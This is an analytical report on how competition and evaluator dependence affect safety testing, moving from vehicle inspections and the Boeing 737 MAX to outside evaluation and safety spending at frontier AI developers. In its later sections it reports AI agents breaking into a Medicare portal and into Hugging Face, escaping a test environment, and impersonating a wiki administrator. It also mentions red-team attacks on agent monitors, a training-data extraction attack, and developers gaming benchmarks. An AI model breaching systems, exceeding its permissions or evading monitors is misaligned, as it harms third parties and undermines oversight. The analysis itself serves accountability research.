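### Inspectors whose customers want a pass

Emissions tests protect people who breathe the exhaust, but drivers choose the testing station. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 private stations in New York State. The state fixed the price, so stations couldn't compete by charging less. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since 7 percent of cars failed, each extra rival led stations to pass roughly one in a hundred of the cars that should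 have failed.

Two comparisons suggest that stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars because they cheated, not because local cars were cleaner. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. The effect was also largely confined to cars built before 2001, whose tests a mechanic could rig more easily. Each nearby competitor raised the pass rate of a station in its first year of business about four times as much as that of an established station.

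*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile. The government there decides how many firms may test cars in each area, and about half the areas have only one. In data from 15 million tests of cars at least ten years old, the arrival of a rival raised the pass rate for smog tests from 90 to about 95 percent, so stations caught only half as many polluting cars. Air pollution in those areas rose by about 20 percent. The change was sharpest where a monopoly ended, and further entrants added little. This would explain the small effects researchers found in the United States, where most stations already had plenty of competition.

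Stations also became more lenient about brakes and other safety equipment, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in road accidents. Drivers whose cars pass still have a reason to repair brakes they learn are worn, or to drive carefully, but they have no such reason to fix an exhaust that harms other people.

A vehicle-testing station that tests honestly loses customers if a competing station cheats. In theory, both should prefer that everyone test honestly, since they would share the same drivers as if both cheated, without risking their licences. But strict enforcement did not solve the problem. Barahona and colleagues therefore recommend a single operator in each area, chosen by competitive public tender. Their alternative is to assign each driver to a station and make switching costly.

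### Shopping for a favourable result

Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them, while investors read the ratings for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until Fitch's share of ratings in a typical industry grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared industries in which Fitch grew at different rates. It found that where Fitch had a larger share, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less well.

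In one version of the analysis, where Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as investment grade. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. In line with Keeley's argument about banks, Becker and Milbourn suggest that rating agencies protect their reputation for accuracy because it brings future business, and that a new competitor makes this business less valuable.

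Bae, Kang and Wang dispute the result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), which allowed for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that the older agencies' ratings of government debt were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. The inspection studies are stronger evidence, particularly the one from Chile, which followed the same cars and stations before and after a rival opened.

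More testers can weaken a test even if every one of them is honest. Suppose an AI model has a dangerous fault and each tester has an 80 percent chance of finding it. A developer that hires one tester has a 20 percent chance of a clean report. If it can hire five and publish only the best result, the chance that at least one of them misses the fault is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent.

If the developer has to publish all five reports, the chance that the fault appears in none of them is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. Both figures assume that the testers' mistakes are independent, which is optimistic if they use the same methods. Extra testers therefore help or hurt depending on who controls the reports. Testers who want repeat business also have a reason to give the result that gets them hired, and this dishonesty makes shopping for a favorable report worse.

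### Changing who picks the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit, and each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Audits often cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include, so some auditors evidently skipped the measurements. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59 percent of the plants broke the legal limit on particulate emissions, but standard audits led to citations for only 7 percent.

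Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. Half the plants kept the old system. For the other half, the trial made four changes:

- The plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements.
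- A technical agency repeated some of the readings without warning, and auditors knew that each had a 20 percent chance of a recheck.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't chosen them. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator began requiring random assignment in 2015.

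Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much random assignment would have achieved without the rechecks. The rechecks would also be the hardest part to copy for AI. Two competent teams measuring the same chimney should get similar readings, but teams of equal competence looking for dangerous abilities in the same model may not. A regulator would therefore struggle to tell whether an evaluator who missed something was lazy or unlucky. But the trial did not depend on changing the number of auditors or factories, so it is useful to people on either side of the argument about concentration.

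### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large passenger jets, so the HHI for that market is around 5,000. In December 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. The following July, American Airlines, a longtime Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing shelved its ideas for an entirely new aircraft and put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

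The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down without pilot input. The software relied on a single sensor, and the pilots' manual didn't mention the software. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

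The US Federal Aviation Administration had authorised Boeing employees to carry out many of the certification checks on its behalf. These employees still depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. In 2020 investigators for the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives blamed the 737 MAX crashes partly on the pressure to keep up with Airbus and on the conflicting loyalties of these employees, some of whom had failed to pass on safety concerns. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so the company had a reason to play down the new software.

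This case can support both arguments about concentration. Competition from a single rival was enough to make Boeing hurry. But airlines that wanted to switch had only that rival to turn to, and its waiting list was years long, so Boeing had less to fear from disappointed customers than a company with ten competitors would. Market structure can't be the whole explanation, because Airbus faced the same competition without a comparable disaster.

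The prospect of losses didn't prevent the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. US regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and the crashes and grounding cost Boeing more than 20 billion dollars. A company can fail to prevent even a very expensive accident if managers don't believe it will happen and the people checking their work have reasons not to press their concerns. Like Boeing, AI developers do much of their own testing, under deadlines set partly by competition.

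### Where frontier AI fits

Whether competition improves safety depends heavily on whether buyers can tell which products are safer. When English patients gained a choice of hospitals, they also got information about hospital quality. Buyers of AI have a harder time comparing models on rare faults. If a model leaks confidential text in one of every 100,000 conversations, a company that has 10,000 conversations a month would see a leak about once every ten months, assuming it noticed every one. It could take the company years to learn from its own experience that a rival's model leaks half as often.

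Fixed prices push firms to compete on quality as customers judge it. That was good for heart-attack patients in England and bad for people with asthma in New York. Chatbot subscriptions sold at a steady price resemble these cases. Businesses that negotiate discounts are more like the hospital purchasers before 2006, and a developer might win their business by testing less and charging less.

Frontier AI developers mostly decide which outsiders may examine their models and on what terms, which is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one. So new evaluation companies could have the same effect as new inspection stations, particularly if they are short of customers in their first year.

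An airliner crash kills the airline's own customers, while car exhaust mostly harms people other than the driver. AI can cause both kinds of harm. When a model refuses a request, it inconveniences the user, as a failed emissions test inconveniences a driver, and mostly benefits other people. Competition gives developers a good reason to correct mistaken refusals. But a user who wants help with a cyberattack, or who is merely tired of refusals, will also prefer the more permissive supplier. Competition could therefore make models more reliable for paying customers but less safe for everyone else.

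The number of rivals affects these two kinds of harm differently. In Chile, most of the damage came when a second firm entered, so going from five AI developers to three would probably do little to make them stricter with users again. In the English hospital data, quality varied with concentration across the whole range of markets, so the same reduction could still deprive paying customers of some of the benefits of competition.

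## What can outsiders test when developers hold the models, compute and data?

Anyone with a subscription can try to make a frontier model misbehave. But outsiders need the developer's cooperation to learn how the model was trained, what its unreleased successor can do, or how much harm it has already caused. In 2026 developers gave outside evaluators more access than before, and the evaluators published some sharp criticism. Developers can still refuse requests, and they usually influence which evidence becomes public.

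### Who tests frontier models

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Their staff can work with a model long before its release, switch off its safeguards and look through its training records. Nearly everyone else needs the developer's permission to do the same, whoever pays them.

| Evaluator | Who grants access | Who pays | How long testing lasts | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
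| Developer's own staff | Nobody needs to | The developer | Throughout development | The developer |
| Government institutes | The developer, usually by voluntary agreement | Taxpayers | A limited period before release, sometimes longer | The institute, usually after the developer checks for secrets |
| Non-profits such as METR | The developer | Donors, with free use of models from developers | Three to eleven weeks for METR's work inside companies in 2026 | The evaluator, though the developer can often remove confidential material |
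| Contractors | The developer | Usually the developer | As the contract says | Usually the developer |
| Academics | The developer, through its terms of use; nobody for open-weight models | Universities and grants | As long as the money lasts | The academics |

Government institutes have their own money but still depend on developers for access. The American institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 to test models before and after release. The European Union is an exception, at least in law, because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

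METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Californian non-profit that studies what AI agents can do without human help. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access and free use of their models. It takes no other payment from them. METR's *Updates* report that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

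Some of METR's projects are very small. In March 2026 it reported that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October it described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one person from Redwood Research, another non-profit. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

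### What a withheld report does to the incentive

Suppose a model has a fault that would cost its developer $100 million in lost sales and legal claims if it became public, and that fixing it would cost $30 million. An evaluator with full access and no restrictions has an 80 percent chance of finding and publishing the fault. Ignoring it would cost the developer $80 million on average, so the developer pays for the fix.

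Now suppose the developer turns down half of the requests that would expose such faults, and keeps half of the remaining bad findings out of print. The chance of publication falls to

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20 percent.

Ignoring the fault now costs 20 million dollars on average, which is less than the fix. The developer has the same model, the same customers and the same fault, but control over testing has removed its reason to act. (Users might still find the fault on their own, which would restore some of that reason.)

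Careful developers lose out too, because customers discount good reports when they suspect that bad ones go unpublished. Paul Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that buyers treat silence as a bad sign when they know a seller has information about its product, so the seller does better to publish even a mediocre result. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that the pressure to publish weakens when buyers can't tell whether the seller has anything to disclose.

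For example, suppose that 50 of 100 models have a serious fault, and that evaluators test 40 of the 100 and always detect the fault. The developers of the 20 models that pass publish the results, while the developers of the 20 that fail say nothing. Of the 80 models without a published report, 50 are faulty, or 62.5 percent. A developer that withheld a failed test therefore looks only slightly worse to customers than the average developer, whose model has a 50 percent chance of being faulty. If customers knew that evaluators had tested all 100 models, they could infer that every model without a report was faulty.

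In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR assessed whether AI agents inside those companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they couldn't make such an operation hard to shut down. Until it approved the release of its confidential information, each company could leave the pilot without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

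The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR acknowledged how much it needed their goodwill. Partly for that reason, it offered the silent exit and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions (the passages a company removes before publication). It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety. This last choice most weakens the argument that competition rewards safety, because a bank choosing between two suppliers needs to compare how safe they are.

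Concentration makes this dependence worse, because an evaluator of frontier models has only about five possible hosts and can't easily replace one that shuts it out. It isn't the root of the problem, however. A small developer in a crowded market could refuse access just as easily. More developers would also stretch the evaluators, and METR had only about 35 employees in September 2026, according to Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

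### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of a frontier developer so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than in the past, and how much of the speed-up came from using AI to do the research. These questions matter for safety because faster progress leaves less time for testing. If models improve twice as fast, they change as much during a three-month test as they used to in six months.

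The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, holding about fifteen interviews and going through internal records. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which included training metrics, compute figures, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

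METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, the kind a computer can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

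Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR wrote that it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted evidence includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of what might slow the research down. METR had negotiated the right to say that evidence was missing and whether its findings depended on it, and used that right in a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

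Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same case and conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The defence is reasonable, since anyone worried about racing should hesitate to demand that the leader publish its methods. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

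Anthropic could also decline individual requests, and about halfway through, it dropped one planned check. METR was going to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe. METR had not reached any conclusion when the check ended, so nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But the split would have been the best direct evidence of how much any frontier developer invests in safety.

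METR's access let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what it believed internally. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, an account of the dangers from its models, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

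A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. That conclusion would have been much harder to reach from the public report alone.

Anthropic deserves some credit for releasing these findings while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. They were awkward because its chief executive had just called for a slowdown, but they were not obviously bad for business, since investors might be glad to learn that a company's products are improving twice as fast. So the episode is a weak test of whether Anthropic would release a finding that could drive customers away.

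An earlier review is more reassuring, because METR criticised the developer bluntly even though it wants to be invited back. In May 2026 METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's previous Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The report relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the claim only because other evidence had appeared since, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

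The terms have also improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. But a reviewer who knows that the subject holds a veto may soften the draft in advance, and no redaction notice would show this. In November METR had control over its own conclusions, though not over the supporting evidence, which Anthropic controlled.

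### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic wants this kind of access to become permanent. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. They would check that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea.

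Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work. Six METR employees are based in Anthropic's offices and use company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reports that they have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto their published risk analysis. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in, or depend on, the company they evaluate.

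Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges, a persistent critic of the plan, objects that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people to watch a company with thousands of employees, that free tokens are a form of payment, and that METR's staff have close social ties to the people they evaluate. METR acknowledges such ties.

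The objection about removal is the strongest. METR has plenty of money from donors, so the tokens probably matter less to it than the access, which no donor can replace. METR noted in its November assessment that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. But removing METR would also hurt Anthropic, because it has made a public commitment, and journalists, customers and its own staff would ask what METR had found. Turning down more requests would do Anthropic less harm because it attracts less attention.

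The small number of evaluators also seriously limits what outsiders can test. Two and a half people took eleven weeks to give a rough answer to one question. At that rate, six people might answer a dozen such questions a year, and Anthropic releases new models every few months.

Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators, as the factories in Gujarat once chose their auditors, and outsiders would have difficulty noticing if it picked an undemanding one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can, because other scientists can't judge the quality of an investigation from its verdict alone. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. Publishing the evidence would be a partial remedy, since a company would find it much harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. METR's assessment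 of Anthropic, published six weeks later, fell well short of Cotra's standard, though not by METR's choice.

The essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A legal duty to embed evaluators would answer the objection that they could be removed, provided the law also specified who picks them and what companies may redact.

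### Tests that developers pay for or practise on

Customers who can't evaluate models themselves often look at public scores. One of the best-known rankings comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers had privately tested many versions there and could choose which to make public. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

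A developer that enters many versions and publishes only the best score can benefit from luck alone. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error of about 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. A small developer that enters one version doesn't get this advantage. Developers can also use data from the site to learn what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all this data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30 percent.

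The site's operators replied that they had announced the policy in 2024 and that any developer could use it. They disputed some of the figures. They also pointed out that a model's public score includes fresh votes collected after its release, which would gradually wash out a lucky start. That deals with the random error but not with the ability to learn voters' tastes. In April 2025 an experimental version of Llama 4, which Meta had tuned for conversation, reached second place. The version people could download ranked around thirtieth. (Several of the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked for Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the same leaderboard.)

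A developer's funding of a benchmark can raise similar doubts. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, when earlier models had managed around 2 percent. Epoch AI disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, because its contract with OpenAI had prevented it from saying so earlier. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see most of the solutions.

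Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that Epoch should have insisted on being open, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch held back the solutions to about 50 of them as a check. When it tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10 percent. This doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the announced one, probably used less computing time, and was tested on a somewhat different set of problems. But nobody outside OpenAI could have determined whether it had cheated in December 2024, when the score was widely reported.

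Both cases concern tests of ability, where developers want high scores, but on a test for dangerous knowledge, such as how to grow a pathogen, a developer wants a low score. A developer that has seen the questions can train its model to refuse those particular ones, which makes the model look safer than it is.

### What university researchers lack

Academics have the most freedom to publish of any outsiders, but the fewest resources. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 scientists at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), and two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three out of five or lower. Respondents most often had between one and eight graphics processors at a time. That is enough to study small models, but far from enough to train a frontier model with and without a safety method and compare the results.

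Open-weight models let outsiders test a good deal. Researchers can download one, examine its internals, remove its safeguards and publish what they find. But the best of these models are some months behind the frontier and lack a commercial service's filters and monitoring, so the results may not apply to frontier commercial systems.

Academics studying closed models have to use the same service as customers, but that can be enough to find serious faults. In 2023, a team led by Milad Nasr found that if they asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it would eventually print text from its training data, including people's contact details. The attack cost about 200 dollars. The team told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. However, several of its members worked for Google DeepMind and had the support of a large company.

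A graduate student would have more to fear. Developers' terms of use often forbid people to provoke harmful output or get around safeguards, even for research, so the student could lose the account or face legal threats. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined this in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They compared AI with software security, where many companies invite strangers to report flaws, promise not to sue those who follow the rules, and often pay a reward. They recommended three changes:

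- Researchers should report flaws in a standard form and follow agreed rules while looking for them.
- Developers should accept reports about all kinds of flaws, not just security holes, and should give good-faith researchers legal protection.
- A shared organisation should pass each report to every developer it may affect, because a trick that works on one model often works on others.

These changes would make a bad finding more likely to reach the public, so developers would have more to lose by ignoring it. They would also burden developers much less than embedded evaluators would. But they wouldn't let outsiders test unreleased models, and they wouldn't give academics more compute.

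Records of use are harder to share. If a fault appears in one of every 100,000 conversations, a researcher needs about 300,000 test conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. At five cents each, those would cost 15,000 dollars. A university could afford that, but the researcher has to invent the conversations and may never think of the odd request that triggers the fault. A developer whose users hold a billion conversations a day gets 300,000 real ones in under half a minute. Privacy is a good reason not to give those conversations to outsiders, but a weaker reason to withhold counts of how often each kind of failure occurs, which researchers could use to decide where to look.

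### Who hears about an accident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an online portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

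For about three months, the government could not warn the people responsible for similar portals, and OpenAI's customers could not take the breach into account when deciding how much freedom to give its agents. A developer may have good reasons to delay a public announcement, such as fixing the weakness before others copy the attack, but those reasons would not have stopped OpenAI from telling the affected government privately. Such a delay also weakens the incentive to invest in safety, because bad news drives away fewer customers when it comes out months late and the developer may already be selling a newer model.

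As with the Medicare breach, the public learned late about another incident involving OpenAI's agents. The agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together, at one point imitating an administrator's username. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before the story came out, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026).

OpenAI has since described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as of mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). It also let METR investigate another incident, in which its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This openness could lose OpenAI customers. If two developers each have 20 incidents in a year, and one publishes 19 while the other publishes two, a customer who compares the published records will choose the second developer until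 someone outside both companies can count the incidents.

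## How much do developers spend on safety?

Developers publish even less about their safety spending than about their accidents. No frontier developer fully reports the money, staff and compute it devotes to safety, or the delays it accepts for safety. The most informative public evidence is a set of compute figures from Anthropic, which covers only eight days. The public also has an estimate of monitoring costs from OpenAI, a columnist's rough headcount and a count of research publications.

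### One week of compute at Anthropic

On 17 September 2026, days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One of its three measurements was how the company divides its compute. Anthropic chose it partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

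Safety research used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家. For research and development that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was about 12 percent. The share for the rest, which presumably included most model training, must therefore have been below 6 percent.

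Anthropic counted safety research narrowly, leaving out work that improves both safety and capability and the compute that runs its safety classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. It also pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. A team studying why a model deceives people might need months of staff time but few chips, so its share of compute understates the amount of work it does.

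A single week is a short sample. If Anthropic had started a training run the next week that raised its research compute by half, the safety share would have fallen from 6 to 4 percent, even with the same amount of compute going to safety. Anthropic also took the measurement itself, using what it calls a prototype method. METR planned to examine the same split during its autumn assessment, but Anthropic dropped that check.

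### What 6 percent might be in dollars

Converting the share into a dollar amount requires knowing how much Anthropic spends on research compute. Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese companies published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026, but the Anthropic figures are less reliable because they come from press reports of the company's own projections in late 2025.

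| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included with staff | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

These categories don't separate safety from other work, but they show that about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development. That share may have risen since. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

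Josh You reported that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If 60 to 73 percent of that paid for research and development, and safety took 6 percent of the research and development spending all quarter, Anthropic spent roughly $360 million to $440 million on compute for safety research. This estimate is rough because it applies one week's share to the whole quarter and assumes every hour of chip time cost the same.

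*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including only about $500 million on the final training runs of the models it released. Final runs accounted for about 23 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai. If Anthropic's spending resembled OpenAI's, the six percent it used for safety research was more than half as much compute as it used for final training runs.

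Securities filings need not show how much a company spends on safety, although a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in them. American accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development costs, but not to divide them by purpose. In its filing, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", as Gan quotes it. It lists research, model development, customers and internal work as uses, with no separate entry for safety.

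The same filing states that demand for Anthropic's compute has historically exceeded its capacity. Safety research therefore costs Anthropic more than the rent on the chips, because Anthropic could have used them to serve paying customers or train a better model sooner.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response and includes the only recent figure the company has given for how much compute a safety measure uses.

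The figure concerns a new monitoring system. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine what the model did and how it reasoned. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious violation within another 30. The system covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools. For Astra, it covers all work with tools.

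OpenAI estimates that its safety monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covers (the compute used to run models rather than train them), though the increase varies considerably by task. OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the extra compute (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*).

The figures of 20 percent for OpenAI and 6 percent for Anthropic are not directly comparable measures of safety spending, because a percentage depends on the total used to calculate it. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for research and development, including 30 for inference that it monitors and 6 for the monitors. The monitors' compute is equal to 20 percent of the compute for the inference they cover, but 6 percent of all research and development compute.

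The two companies also counted different activities, so a difference between their percentages doesn't necessarily mean they spend differently on safety. Anthropic's figure covers safety research but not its classifiers, while OpenAI's covers running monitors but not research. OpenAI says it is investing "aggressively" in alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, but gives no share or amount.

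OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. Experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

The pause may have cost more than the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, two weeks of all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would cost about $1.1 billion. If the paused work normally used a tenth of that compute, which is a guess, and the chips sat idle, the pause would have cost $110 million. But OpenAI could have moved other work onto the chips. The larger loss would then come later, if its next models reached customers after a rival's, and measuring spending as a percentage of compute leaves out that loss.

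### The pledge of 2023

OpenAI once promised much more. In July 2023 it pledged that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the compute it had already secured to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to do the work.

The promise seems to have failed within a year. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its compute had never come close to 20 percent. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team. No published accounts show how much compute OpenAI has given to alignment since then, so it isn't clear whether the company will meet its four-year pledge by July 2027.

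The pledge became easier to keep over time because it covered only compute secured by July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute then and promised 20. If its compute has tripled each year, about as fast as its spending has grown, it had 2,700 units three years later, and the promised 20 were less than 1 percent of them. Keeping the pledge would have taken a large share of OpenAI's compute only in the first year or so, when OpenAI reportedly refused the requests.

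In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, a larger share than either company has reported. Their target concerns money rather than chips, and ethical use covers more than Anthropic's safety research, so the 6 percent figure doesn't measure how far short Anthropic falls.

### Counting people

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated that the people at AI companies who focus on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight" (Olson 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*). A long-haul aircraft seats about 250 to 400 people. Olson also wrote that investment in safety-oriented roles looked negligible next to the money going into more powerful systems.

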